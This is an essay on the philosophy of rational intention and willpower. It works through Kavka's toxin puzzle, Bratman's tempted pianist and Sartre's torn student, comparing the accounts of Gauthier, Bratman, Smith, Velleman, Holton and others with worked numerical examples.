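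Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself, such as its consequences, so people can't simply command themselves to form one whenever they would be paid for it. The million dollars gives the woman a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, because by the afternoon drinking can't affect whether she gets the money. She therefore can't intend to drink for a million dollars, just as she couldn't believe for a million dollars that it is raining when she can see that it is dry.

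Even without brain scanners, intentions often bring benefits that don't depend on carrying them out. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* gives the example of someone who decides between two options now so that she can stop thinking about them and get on with an important task. Another person may intend to return a favour because she will receive it only if she sincerely intends to return it.

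### Two ways through the decision tree

Kavka doesn't put a dollar value on the illness, so suppose avoiding it is worth $10,000 to the woman. Her decision tree has two choice points. At midnight she either forms the intention or doesn't. If she doesn't, she gets nothing and the tree ends. If she does, she gets $1,000,000 and reaches the second choice point in the afternoon. If she then drinks, the outcome is worth $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $990,000 to her, and if she leaves the vial alone, it is worth $1,000,000.

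A sophisticated chooser decides now based on what she predicts she will prefer and do later, so she works backwards from the end of the decision tree. In the afternoon she will prefer $1,000,000 to $990,000, so she will not drink the toxin. That rules out forming the intention and then drinking, since she would not carry out the plan. She also cannot plan to form the intention and then not drink, because expecting not to drink prevents her from intending to. She therefore does not form the intention and earns nothing.

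A resolute chooser carries out the plan she judged best at the start, even if she later prefers not to. At midnight she compares the plans she can adopt. She can intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, which is worth $990,000, or do neither, which is worth $0. She adopts the first plan, and the scanner detects her intention. In the afternoon she drinks the toxin, although by then she would rather not.

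The two women have the same information and the same desires. The sophisticated one loses $990,000 only because she correctly predicts that she will choose whatever is best for her in the afternoon. Greene points out in *Rationality and Success* (2013) that agents who follow standard decision theory choose this way, picking the option that is best at the time of decision. Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice in 1990, objected that this makes rationality a handicap. He wanted an account of rationality "as a positive capacity, not a liability" (quoted in Greene 2013).

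Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, rejects the reply that the billionaire is simply paying people to be irrational, so it is unsurprising that rational people end up with less money. He argues that a person's rationality doesn't limit what she can do in the way that a lack of strength or talent does. The woman is able to swallow the toxin, and whether she does depends on what she takes her reasons to be. If those reasons come from her aim that her life go as well as possible, Gauthier finds it troubling that acting on them should predictably make her life go worse.

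### Gauthier's case for drinking

Gauthier begins with two farmers, adapted from a story of Hume's. One farmer's crops will be ready to harvest next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, he doesn't care about his neighbour, and he is a poor liar. Once his own crops are in, helping his neighbour would take work and gain him nothing. His neighbour can see this and doesn't help him, so both harvest alone. The farmer could get help only by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he would return it, and he can't sincerely assure anyone that he will do what he expects to have sufficient reason not to do.

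Gauthier thinks the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. The farmer should assess whole courses of action and ask whether keeping his commitment leaves him at least as well off as he would have been if he had never made one. If it does, he should do the best thing compatible with the commitment, regardless of what he could gain by breaking it.

In the toxin case, the woman who keeps her commitment ends up with $990,000, and she would have nothing if she had never made it. She should therefore drink. The $1,000,000 she could have by not drinking is irrelevant, since she could never have adopted that course as a plan. If she discovered in the afternoon that the toxin would cause her suffering equivalent to losing $1,200,000, her commitment would turn out to be foolish and Gauthier would release her from it.

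Gauthier also asks what she would be willing to do if the billionaire allowed her to bind herself. She might spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. She would have a wretched night and then a day's illness, but a million dollars would make it worthwhile. He argues that if this would be rational, it must be at least as rational just to make up her mind to drink the toxin and avoid the night on the couch.

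Gauthier's opponent can agree that deciding to drink would be the best thing for the agent to do, if she could, and still maintain that drinking is irrational. On this view, she would do well to talk herself into the false belief that drinking is rational. Gauthier concedes that the position is consistent, but objects that it requires a rational person to find a way around her own rationality. He sees no reason to accept such a theory if another one avoids this.

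But Gauthier's own theory doesn't avoid it altogether. Suppose the billionaire requires an intention to drink whether or not one is paid, and pays only nine in ten of those who form it, chosen by lottery. Someone who would drink in either case can expect 0.9 × 990,000 + 0.1 × (−10,000) = $890,000. If she loses the lottery, drinking leaves her $10,000 worse off than if she had never made the commitment, so by his test she should not drink. She can foresee this at midnight, so she can't form the intention and gets nothing.

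The view in Gauthier's earlier papers implies that she should drink even after losing, because the commitment was a good one when she made it. He abandoned that view because he could not see how sticking to a plan she now knows has failed would serve her aim. He softens the new test by applying it to general policies, so someone who often makes such bets could honour a losing one if the policy as a whole had paid off. Greene prefers to judge plans by their expected value at the outset, which implies that the woman should drink whether she wins or loses.

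Derek Parfit (2001) objects that good results in the past can't justify a disastrous act now. He imagines that he has become someone who ignores threats, and that he would have died some time ago if he hadn't. Now someone threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. Because his disposition has already benefited him more than it will harm him, Gauthier's view implies that he should keep the coconut and be blown to pieces. Parfit allows that such a view has some appeal when applied to promises. But no one is relying on the woman to drink. She would be making herself ill because of a payment that is hers whatever she does, and she should still drink by Gauthier's test even if the illness cost her $900,000.

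### The principle linking intention to execution

Both sides accept the linking principle, that a person can rationally intend to do something later only if she can expect that doing it will then be rational. This principle makes the puzzle hard because it rules out the answer that the woman should form the intention but not act on it. If forming the intention is rational, drinking must be too. Gauthier starts from the benefits of the intention and concludes that she should drink.

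Bratman reasons in the opposite direction. By the afternoon, drinking will bring her nothing but a day's illness, so she should not drink. She knows this at midnight, so as a rational planner she cannot form the intention and has to give up the million. This argument combines the linking principle with what the lecture notes on Bratman from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) call the standard view, that what it is rational to do depends on how the agent ranks her options when she acts. Resolute choosers reject that view and go by how they ranked their options when they made the plan. According to the notes, this leaves too little room for agency at the time of action, as if the agent were a machine locked into its plan.

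Bratman thinks that plans should be stable, but his reasons for thinking so give the woman little reason to drink the toxin in the afternoon. One is that people have limited time and attention, but she needs only a moment to see that drinking would be pointless. The other, which Bratman (1999) explains in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, is that people need to predict what they will do in order to coordinate their activities, but nothing else she has planned depends on her drinking. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman also wants to avoid an analogue of "rule-worship", the fault of following a generally useful rule in a case where it plainly does no good. His later no-regret condition, which concerns how she would feel about her choice at the end of the plan, gives her no reason to drink either.

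The woman might still hope to avoid reconsidering her intention in the afternoon. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the linking principle. The weak version forbids an intention that she believes she should later reconsider and revise. The strong version forbids any intention that she believes she should revise *if* she reconsidered it. The strong version rules out intending to drink, since she knows that if she reconsidered, she would conclude that she shouldn't drink. On the weak version she could intend to drink, provided that it would be rational not to reconsider. This revives the original dispute, because the habit of not reconsidering would be worth $990,000 to her at midnight and would cost her $10,000 in the afternoon.

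She can't get round the principle by willpower alone. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, discusses Howard Sobel's suggestion that a person can make a decision irrevocable in her head, much as she might handcuff herself to the stove so that she can't answer the door. Mintoff replies that being unable to do otherwise is not the same as intending. Someone in handcuffs may be struggling to escape, and she can't reconsider her situation when she learns something new, as she could reconsider an intention. If the woman made herself unable to refuse the toxin in this way, there would be no intention for the scanner to detect.

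Sobel also describes a much smaller offer. He will give someone a nickel now if she now intends to hand him a red pencil in five minutes, and she can keep the nickel even if she doesn't hand over the pencil. It seems that a rational person could get the nickel. Mintoff infers that her intention must have made it rational to hand over the pencil, although before that she had a slight reason not to bother. If so, an intention can make it rational to do something that was not rational before, as Gauthier claims. But handing over a pencil is almost no trouble, and a faint preference for doing what she said she would do could be enough to make it rational. To outweigh the toxin, doing what she said she would do would have to be worth more than $10,000 to her.

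### What her idealised self would want

On Smith's account, the woman's reasons for drinking and her reasons for getting herself to intend to drink must be worked out separately, because her fully rational self could want one without the other. In the afternoon, that self would know that the money is in the bank and that drinking would add nothing, so she would want the actual woman not to drink. Smith's later ideas about helping and not interfering don't change this. The man who failed to turn up at the cinema let his friend down because she had acted on a false belief he gave her, but the billionaire cares only about what the woman intends at midnight and has told her that she may change her mind.

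The idealised self would want the woman to have the intention at midnight, since she would gain $990,000 by it even if she then drank the toxin. If the contract allowed a hypnotist who charged $50,000, she would have good reason to hire him, because she would still be left with at least 1,000,000 − 50,000 − 10,000 = $940,000. This holds even though a fully rational woman could not have formed the intention by deliberating. The idealised self advises the actual woman, who may benefit from acquiring an attitude that her adviser would never have.

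But the attitude would be incoherent by Smith's own standard. If the woman believes that her fully rational self would want her not to drink, coherence requires her desires to match that belief. Smith's account thus gives her reason to get into a state of mind she could have only by being less than fully rational, which is the position of Gauthier's opponent.

A defender of Gauthier might appeal to Smith's claim that an ideal agent has a robust capacity to satisfy her desires. Someone who can earn the million seems to have more of that capacity than someone who can't, so perhaps the ideal agent is a resolute chooser. But even a resolute ideal agent, acting as an adviser, might not tell the actual woman to drink. Because the money is already in the bank, the adviser could admire resolve in general and still want this woman to avoid a pointless illness.

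### Whether drinking would make sense to her

For Velleman, whether the woman should drink depends on whether she would understand herself in doing so. He holds that intentions are self-fulfilling beliefs. Holton points out in *Free Will XV* that a person may be able to choose among several incompatible beliefs of this kind and be right whichever she adopts. But such a belief only adds to a motive the person already has, and the woman has no motive to drink in the afternoon. If she told herself at midnight that she was going to drink, she would have good evidence that she was wrong.

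Suppose Kavka's woman somehow forms the intention anyway and now has the vial in front of her. She has been expecting to drink, and on Velleman's view people are inclined to do what they expect of themselves, so her intention gives her some inclination to drink. But she could easily explain leaving the vial alone, since she has the money and doesn't want to be ill. To explain drinking, she would have to cite a purpose she had already achieved that morning, so leaving the vial alone seems to make more sense.

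A different woman might find it more natural to drink. If she knows that she always finishes what she sets out to do, she could see drinking as the last step in earning her million, and she would be puzzled if she poured the toxin down the sink. Since she could foresee this, she could also form the intention at midnight. Hinchman (2017), who both criticises and borrows from Velleman's work, proposes something similar to explain why people can rationally follow through on intentions they would abandon if they deliberated again. On his view, someone who commits herself expects that her later self will be "swept along" by a narrative understanding of what she is doing. Kavka largely excludes this woman from the puzzle when he rules out people who take pride in never breaking a promise to themselves.

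These verdicts are inferences from Velleman's general theory, and he could give the woman's earlier expectation more weight. But the theory has no rule that forming an intention always makes carrying it out intelligible. Whether carrying it out is intelligible depends on what she is like and what she knows about herself.

### A dispute among planners

Smith's and Bratman's accounts both favour leaving the vial alone for the woman in Kavka's toxin puzzle, and Velleman's probably does too, so the three don't conflict over whether she should drink. Gauthier and McClennen argue for drinking. They are closer to Bratman than to Smith or Velleman, because they share his view that an earlier plan can properly limit what a person considers later. The main split is therefore within the planning tradition, over where plans get their authority. For Gauthier, it comes from the benefits of being able to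 commit oneself, including benefits one has already received. Bratman's grounds for keeping plans stable, such as limited time and the need to coordinate, give the woman no reason to drink once she has been paid.

At midnight, Smith's account gives the woman a reason to acquire an intention that Bratman considers irrational, but the two are assessing different things. Bratman's argument concerns what she can rationally intend on the basis of deliberation, and it doesn't rule out visiting a hypnotist. Smith's account could recommend the visit without implying that she could have reached the same intention by reasoning. The billionaire's contract doesn't let her use a hypnotist in any case, so neither account requires her to do anything that the other forbids.

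## A pianist tempted to drink before a performance

Kavka's woman has no reason to drink the toxin once she has been paid, and she will never be glad that she drank it. Bratman's pianist also stops wanting to do what he planned, but only for a while. He performs every evening after dinner. A second glass of wine spoils his playing, so each day he resolves to refuse it. When someone offers him the glass, he prefers to drink it, and afterwards he regrets drinking it. In a review of Bratman's book *Faces of Intention*, Palma (2000) stresses that the pianist is not a compulsive drinker and is able to refuse. The puzzle is whether he can rationally refuse the wine at a moment when he would rather drink it.

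### A preference that reverses and returns

The pianist learns nothing new between breakfast and dinner that would explain his change of mind. The psychiatrist George Ainslie traces such reversals to the way people discount future rewards. On his hypothesis, the present value V of a reward is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is what the reward is worth when it arrives, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. The curve is a hyperbola, so the value climbs very fast just before the reward arrives.

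Count the hours from eight in the morning. The second glass comes at hour 10 and is worth 50 to the pianist when he drinks it. Playing well comes at hour 13 and is worth 100, and he can't have both. If k = 1 per hour, the values are:

| Hour | Second glass | Playing well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 |
| 8 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| 9.5 | 50/1.5 = 33.3 | 100/4.5 = 22.2 |

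In the morning, the pianist values playing well more than the wine, and he resolves to refuse it. He values the two equally at hour 8, and from then on he values the wine more. By hour 9.5, when he sits down to eat, the wine's value to him is higher by 11.1. After dinner he cares only about the concert, and if he drank, he wishes he hadn't.

Discounting alone would not make him change his mind. If he took off a constant 10 per cent for each hour of delay, playing well would be worth 2 × 0.9³ = 1.46 times as much as the glass at every hour up to dinner.

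A sophisticated chooser, who predicts at breakfast what he will prefer at dinner, could eat somewhere that serves no wine, or bet a friend $100 that he will refuse wine at dinner. But the bet gives him a new reason to refuse, and Bratman asks whether the resolution can make refusing rational without a new reason.

Ainslie suggests that the pianist treat tonight's choice as a predictor of his choices on later nights, so that a long series of good performances seems to depend on it. At hour 9.5, however, the formula discounts the value of tomorrow's performance to 3.5 and tomorrow's glass to 2.0, and later evenings count for even less, so the pianist would have to believe that about six months of nightly concerts were at stake before they outweighed the wine's lead of 11.1.

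Palma reports Bratman's objection that refusing a drink tonight must help cause the later refusals, not merely be evidence that the pianist tends to refuse. Bratman compares the proposal to a choice in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. In that choice, someone leaves behind a box of money because leaving it is good evidence that a second box is full, although she can no longer affect what is in the second box.

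### The no-regret condition

In *Bratman on Intending*, Alberts describes Bratman as dissatisfied with both sophisticated and resolute choice. Sophisticated choice can't explain why the pianist should refuse the drink when his present ranking favors it. Resolute choice is too restrictive, because it doesn't let people change their plans when their ranking changes.

Bratman's alternative is the no-regret condition, which depends on how the agent will regard the choice at "plan's end", when the plan is over. The pianist and Kavka's woman both expect to regret drinking and to be glad if they refuse. Since he planned to refuse and she planned to drink, this gives him, but not her, grounds to stick to the plan. *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014) applies the argument only where the person has no relevant new information, so it gives the pianist no reason to refuse the wine if he learns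 that the club has burned down.

*Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) uses the example of a diner who hopes to work after dinner to explain how expected regret can matter. Because stable plans are useful, the diner should presume in favour of his policy of stopping at one glass, even when he reconsiders it. This presumption only places a burden of proof on abandoning the policy. Bratman doesn't count the policy as a further reason to refuse a second glass, since people could then create reasons for doing something simply by deciding to do it. A clear present preference for something else normally meets the burden, and ignoring it would be "policy worship". But a planning agent identifies with how she will see things later. If the diner knows that he will regret acting on his preference, the preference loses some of its authority, and the presumption can stand.

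Bratman also has an argument that doesn't depend on regret. The diner's wish for a second glass "just this once" guides only his next few minutes, while his one-glass policy organises his evenings over months and so better represents where he stands. On its own, this argument would also count against sensible exceptions. A wish to drink a toast at a sister's wedding is just as fleeting, and many people would be right to act on it. The appeal to expected regret handles this case better, since few people regret such a toast.

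Not all regret should count, however. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman distinguishes regretting a decision from being disappointed by its results. He also imagines a man who is about to join a cult that will make him hate his parents. Before joining, the man plans to spend a week showing them how much he loves them, although he expects to regret that week for the rest of his life. His expected regret gives him no reason to cancel the visit, because he doesn't think the regret will be fair. If only fair regret counts, Bratman needs to show that the pianist's view after the concert is fairer than his view at dinner. He can't show this just by pointing out that the later view comes last and stays with the pianist, because the same is true of the cult member's regret.

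Chrisoula Andreou thinks Bratman's dinner case supports less than he claims on either of two readings, which might be these. On the first, the diner prefers one-glass evenings as a general pattern but thinks a single exception tonight would be worth it. These attitudes are compatible, since one exception barely disturbs the pattern, and if he is right about both, drinking isn't clearly giving in to temptation. On the second, every evening offers an equally attractive exception, and together the exceptions would ruin the pattern. He could see that problem just as clearly at noon, before any preference has shifted, so an argument about shifting preferences doesn't directly address it. The objection has more force against Bratman's diner, who may lose very little through one unproductive evening, than against the pianist as modelled here, for whom each glass means losing a performance worth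 twice as much that same night.

### Governing oneself through dinner

By 2017 Bratman was asking whether the pianist could govern himself by refusing the wine. At dinner he thinks drinking would be better, so if he refuses, he seems to act against his own standpoint and so fail to govern himself at that moment. If he drinks, he breaks that morning's plan and fails to govern himself over time. Yet most people regard exercising willpower as a central example of governing oneself.

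Bratman looks for something else in the pianist's standpoint that could favour refusing the drink. The pianist might reason that his judgement at dinner is probably wrong because he disagrees with it in the morning and will disagree with it again at midnight, but at dinner he thinks those other judgements are mistaken. A bare liking for steadfastness would favour refusing, but Bratman considers it no better than a liking for tidiness. The pianist also can't say that he doesn't want to waste his earlier efforts, because so far he has only made up his mind.

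Bratman proposes instead that people who govern their lives over time also want to do so. If the pianist has this end, his standpoint at dinner already includes a reason to refuse the wine. Suppose the end is worth 15 to him. Refusing is then worth 22.2 + 15 = 37.2, more than the 33.3 for drinking, so he favours refusing and can do so while still governing himself at that moment. If the end is worth only 8, refusing is worth 30.2 and he still favours the wine. Bratman's end supports refusing only if the pianist can refuse while acting from his own standpoint. In this second case he can't, so the end gives refusing no support.

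Bratman has to explain why the same end, self-governance, doesn't also give Kavka's woman a reason to drink the toxin, since drinking it would carry out her earlier plan. He doesn't want the explanation to depend on her caring more about her stomach than about self-governance. Instead, he argues that her plan extends to the time when she looks back on it. He compares an agent's plans over time to a shared activity, such as building a cathedral over several generations, in which each generation intends its work to fit with that of the others. The pianist who refuses the drink acts "together" with his earlier self, who made the resolution, and his later self, who will be glad he kept it, whereas the woman who drinks the toxin acts against her later self, who will think her foolish.

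This argument supports willpower only for people who care enough about governing their own lives. Bratman thinks that end is plausibly worth wanting, but he doesn't claim that it always outweighs others. Hinchman doubts that stable intentions require such a demanding end. An addict who wishes he weren't one can still make firm plans to get his next dose, and people carry out angry or cowardly resolutions that they wouldn't say express who they are.

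### Keeping the question closed

Richard Holton thinks that the pianist does better not to reopen the question. Temptation often changes what people judge best as well as what they want, and with a bottle in front of him the pianist may start to believe that another glass would relax his hands. Holton takes a resolution to be a pair of intentions, here to refuse the glass and not to let anything deflect him from refusing. If both hold, the pianist never works out whether tonight should be an exception. If he did, he would conclude that he should drink, but because he never forms that judgement, he doesn't act against it by refusing.

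Holton defends this by pointing to the benefits of a habit of not reconsidering resolutions. Over ten evenings, a pianist with this habit gets rewards worth 10 × 100 = 1,000, valued when they arrive. One who reconsiders each time, and drinks, gets 10 × 50 = 500. For Holton, an intention raises the threshold for what should make a person reconsider, so the pianist should still reconsider if he hears that the concert is cancelled, but not because he smells the wine.

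Bratman agrees that it is often sensible not to reconsider but points out that tempted people frequently do. A friend who holds out the bottle and asks "Why not?" may be enough to make the pianist reconsider, and Holton's defence doesn't explain why he should refuse after that. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects to an earlier step, arguing that the intention not to be deflected is as vulnerable to temptation as the intention it protects. If the pianist can persuade himself that tonight is an exception to his rule about wine, he can presumably do the same with his rule about reconsidering. Holton could reply that it is easier to change the subject than to think hard about a glass of wine and then refuse it. Psychologists would have to test whether that is true, and the answer may vary from person to person.

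Hinchman thinks Holton's test is too permissive. Holton imagines a perverse god who gives the necessities of life only to people who intend to suffer pointlessly afterwards. He argues that it would then be rational to raise children not to reconsider these intentions, and rational for the children to go through with the suffering. Hinchman replies that each of them would still feel like an idiot, because he could have abandoned the plan once he had received the necessities. Holton can say that the suffering wasn't pointless if it kept a valuable habit alive. The pianist doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because refusing the wine is a useful habit and he will also be glad of it tonight.

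### Whether this morning's resolution counts

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss hold that what is rational for a person at a given time depends only on his state of mind at that time. Suppose a second pianist made no resolution this morning but woke from a nap with a vivid false memory of making one. At dinner the two men believe and want exactly the same things. It would be odd if drinking were irrational for only one of them, when neither could tell which of them he was. Hedden also argues that requirements linking a person's attitudes over time would depend on whether he was still the same person. That question can be very hard to answer in imaginary cases where someone divides into two people, and Hedden doubts that we should have to answer it to know what is rational.

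If this view is right, the pianist could drink before every concert for years and regret it every night without ever being irrational. A defender of the view can call this a misfortune, like that of two people who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

Bratman can accept much of this, since he also defines instrumental rationality in terms of the agent's current attitudes. At dinner the pianist prefers to drink the wine, but he still has his policy, still expects to regret drinking, and may still care about governing his own life. These are all current attitudes. Bratman questions only the assumption that the preference for wine must determine what it is rational for the pianist to do.

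On this reply, the man with the false memory is as rational in refusing the drink as the man who really made the resolution, but only the second man governs himself over time, because he is carrying out a plan he actually made. Anyone who gives this reply must concede to Hedden and Moss that if the pianist has lost his policy by dinner, expects no regret and doesn't care about self-governance, his breakfast resolution alone doesn't make it irrational to drink. Gauthier and McClennen, who defend resolute choice, would find that harder to accept.

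### Which desires the ideal self corrects

To apply Smith's test to the pianist, we have to decide which of his desires to idealise. We could start from the desires he has at dinner. More information won't change them much, since he already knows what the wine will do to his playing. Vividly imagining the wrong notes might bring back his preference for playing well, but it might not, because he can smell the wine and the concert is hours away. If he always gives extra weight to whatever is nearest, his desires may still be coherent at each moment, even though they keep changing.

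Smith also requires desires to be suitably general, and the pianist has more difficulty meeting this requirement. At dinner he wants all his concerts to go well except tonight's, and tomorrow he will make an exception for tomorrow's. He resembles the aunt who wants all her nephews to flourish except the middle one. The wine is in front of him before every concert, so its nearness doesn't make tonight different. If nearness is no better a reason for an exception than being the middle nephew, his ideal self will value the rewards at 50 and 100 and want him to refuse the wine. Someone who thinks nearness matters in itself will not accept this step.

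Smith's 2013 theory accounts for the later performance more directly, because its ideal agent protects her later self's capacities. In three hours the pianist will want to play well, and the wine would make him less able to. His ideal self therefore has a reason to want him to refuse the wine, whether or not his taste for it is corrected.

The ideal self is an adviser, so what it wants the pianist to do also depends on how hard he would find it to refuse. Suppose resisting would make him so tense that the value of refusing fell by 60, from 100 to 40. His adviser would then want him to have the glass, much as Smith's adviser may want a weak-willed man to eat the chocolate. At breakfast, the same adviser would tell him to eat somewhere without wine. If the pianist told a software assistant in the morning to block any order for wine, and at dinner told it to let one through, the assistant would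 need to settle the same question about whose desires to serve.

### A man who always gives in

Velleman describes how a smoker who wants to quit can go to a party imagining that he is a non-smoker. Lighting a cigarette would then make no sense in the part he is playing. The pianist could likewise sit down to dinner imagining that he never drinks before a concert. Hinchman points out that the smoker still knows that he smokes. He can make sense of himself as a non-smoker only as an actor makes sense of a role, by responding emotionally to the story. A strong enough craving may prevent that response.

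Hinchman builds his account of intention from this idea. When the pianist resolves at breakfast not to drink, he is in effect telling a story in which he refuses the wine and plays well. His self at dinner is a character in the story, and his later self, looking back on the evening, is its audience. At dinner he may feel like scoffing at his part, but he can still be carried along by it if the story remains believable, meaning that he expects to recognise himself in it afterwards. Kavka's woman can't tell herself such a story, because she expects to look back and wonder how she could have trusted her intention. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Hinchman (2017) calls the attitude she foresees "trust-regret" and argues that intentions are stable because people aim to avoid it.

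Suppose that the pianist has given in on the last two hundred evenings and knows that he always does. Velleman treats an intention as a self-fulfilling belief, so whether the pianist can intend to refuse depends on how strongly he is moved to do what he expects of himself. If that motive is worth 15, expecting to refuse raises the value of refusing from 22.2 to 37.2, which is more than the 33.3 for drinking, so he refuses. If he expects to drink, the value of drinking rises to 48.3 and he drinks. Either belief would come true, so his record needn't determine what he believes tonight. If the motive is worth only 8, he will drink even if he expects to refuse. He can't sincerely believe that he will refuse if he knows this about himself.

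In that second case, drinking is also what he can most easily explain, since he does it every night. If his ideal self would want him to refuse, Smith's account requires him to refuse, while Velleman's forbids it. The conflict with Bratman is weaker because Bratman argues that refusing can be rational, not that drinking never is. It is also doubtful, after two hundred failures, whether the pianist still has a policy or only wishes he did.

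Hinchman's version is more favorable to the pianist. It allows a person to intend to do something without believing that he will do it, as long as he believes that his intention makes it rational for him to follow through. At dinner the pianist has to trust his earlier self, who made the resolution, and should stop trusting him only if he finds evidence that his earlier self is unreliable. Two hundred lapses show that he is unreliable at dinner, but not that he judges badly at breakfast, and his regret every night suggests that he judges rather well then. The remaining difficulty is that he may be unable to feel motivated by a story that has ended the same way so many times.

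The pianist still has to decide how to use what he knows about himself. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a tension between two attractive ideas. A person deliberating should treat the choice as hers to make and ask only what would be right. But responsible people also predict their own lapses and plan around them. For the pianist, the two ideas apply most naturally at different times of day. At breakfast, he should ask his friend not to offer him the second glass, because it would be irresponsible to ignore the evidence of two hundred evenings. If the friend offers it anyway, "I always give in" would be a poor excuse for taking it, because the pianist can still refuse.

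## Sartre's student, for whom neither option is better

In a 1945 lecture, Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who couldn't rank his options at all, unlike the pianist, who could say at any given hour whether he preferred the wine or the concert. The student could stay in occupied France with his mother, who depended on him, or leave to join the Free French, who were fighting Germany from abroad. He cared deeply about both and had no way to weigh his mother's happiness against a small contribution to a great cause.

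### What a small improvement shows

If the student found the two options equally good, any small advantage should decide the matter. Suppose a neighbour offers to bring his mother firewood if he stays. The firewood makes staying better than it was, so if staying and leaving had been equally good, staying would now be better than leaving. But the student may be exactly as torn as before, in which case he never regarded them as equally good.

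Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives a more everyday example. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Assigning a number to each flavour can't represent these preferences, because pistachio's number would have to equal both mint's and the higher number for mint with chips. The preferences are incomplete, which means that for some pair of options, the person neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. This violates the completeness axiom of expected utility theory.

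A little firewood wouldn't settle the student's mind even if leaving were far better than staying, as long as he didn't know it was. So his indecision doesn't prove that neither option is better. The case is interesting only if he is right that neither is better.

A model can represent the student's preferences with two numbers for each option, one for how well his mother fares and one for how much he helps the war effort. He prefers one option to another only if neither number is lower and at least one is higher.

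| Option | Mother | War |
|---|---|---|
| A: stay | 10 | 0 |
| A-plus: stay, with extra help for his mother | 11 | 0 |
| B: leave and fight | 0 | 10 |
| A-minus: leave, then come home poorer | 9 | 0 |

He prefers A-plus to A, and A to A-minus. He has no preference between B and any of the others.

### Leaving and coming back

The student first decides to stay (A). A month later he sets off to join the Free French (B). Then he changes his mind again and goes home, having lost several weeks and most of his savings (A-minus). Both moves were permissible, since he didn't think B worse than A or A-minus worse than B. But he has ended up with A-minus, which he considers worse than A, and he could have kept A by staying.

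Bratman calls this "shuffling" and credits the problem to a 2001 paper by John Broome. If the student tosses a coin at each of the two choices, he has a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of ending with A-minus. If he tosses one every month for a year, he will change course six times on average and make about three journeys home. If his mother loses one point each time he returns, his preferences allow nine returns and rule out only the tenth, which would leave him with nothing on either scale.

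This is a money pump, like the one that threatens people with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, holds that such arguments can defend every axiom of expected utility theory, which would include completeness. But the argument is weaker against the student, because his preferences merely permit each trade and he could stop at any point. A person with cyclic preferences prefers each trade to keeping what she has, so her preferences lead her to make them all. *There are no coherence theorems* goes further, denying that any theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. A defender of completeness can still object that only luck protects the student, unless something besides his preferences stops him from making every trade.

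### How the three accounts treat switching

On Smith's account, what the student should do depends on what his ideal self would want him to do. That self would be fully informed, so it would know how lonely his mother would be and how much use one more soldier would be, and this might settle the question. But an ideal self could also care about both and have no preference between them, in which case the student may do either. Once he has left to fight, he no longer has the option of staying home, and his ideal self may have no preference between fighting on and going home poorer. Smith's account can therefore permit him to leave and then permit him to return, even though no ideal self would choose leaving and returning poorer over never having left.

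Smith's 1994 convergence requirement would settle the student's choice if all fully rational beings agreed on whether family or country comes first, but they might agree that neither does. His later theory doesn't settle it either, because both options help people in need and Smith leaves the weights of his ideal agent's desires vague. Still, the ideal self is an adviser, and an adviser who foresaw a year of travelling back and forth would tell the student to pick one option and stick to it.

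Bratman uses the student to show that someone can govern himself at every moment and still fail to govern himself over time. The student acts on love for his mother when he stays and on loyalty to his country when he leaves. He never acts against his own standpoint, but his choices aren't connected as the stages of a plan are. Holding on to a larger plan, such as honouring his loyalties, doesn't fully make up for this lack of connection, just as it didn't for the law student who could have kept to criminal law.

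It is harder to explain why a plan should bind someone who could just as reasonably have made the opposite one. Bratman had argued earlier that the function of intentions is to settle questions and so connect what a person does at different times. A critic can reply that they have this function only while the person thinks the reasons strongly favour the plan, which the student never thought. Bratman accepts that his earlier argument is inconclusive and relies instead on his comparison with people who build a cathedral together over generations. Edward McClennen had compared the relation between a person's earlier and later selves to a bargain, but Bratman objects that the earlier self no longer exists to respond when the later one keeps or breaks it.

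So a student who wants to govern his life over time has a further reason to stick with his choice, but that reason may not settle what he should do. Bratman grants this, so his account discourages switching without always forbidding it. He also allows for a real conversion, in which a new project replaces one that has collapsed.

On Velleman's account, the student should do what best fits his view of himself. Before he decides, he can explain staying by love and leaving by patriotism. Once he has decided to stay, he expects to stay, and he would find leaving harder to explain. If he thinks of himself as a steady person, Velleman's account therefore gives much the same guidance as Bratman's. But if he knows that he has never kept to a decision for more than a month, he may be puzzled by the fifth week that he is still at home. Leaving then makes more sense to him than staying, and a month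 after he leaves, coming back makes more sense to him than staying away.

Velleman's account thus favours switching for the fickle student, Smith's may allow it, and Bratman's discourages it. This conflict is weak unless one reads the stability norm as forbidding anyone to drop a plan without a new reason. Then it is strong, because the student has learned nothing new about his mother or the war. Bratman's own discussion of the case supports the milder reading.

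### Whether the decision to stay is a reason to stay

Switching would be easier to criticise if deciding to stay gave the student a new reason to stay. Cullity (2008), in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality*, explains why this is hard to accept. Suppose someone decides to take a drug because he wrongly believes it will cure him. The drug would only harm him, which is a reason of strength 3 against taking it, so before he decides, he should not take it. If his decision created a reason of strength 5 to take it, the balance would then be 5 − 3 = 2 in favour, and his mistaken decision would have made itself correct. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Cullity objects that the reasons for deciding to take the drug are just the reasons for taking it, and responding wrongly to those reasons can't add to them.

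Decisions can still change what people have reason to do. Cullity imagines a shopper in a supermarket queue who notices that his toothpaste costs five cents more than a better brand. He chose badly, but it may no longer be worth going back. Also, if a group has reached a decision by a fair procedure, fairness can give its members a reason to carry it out even if the decision was wrong.

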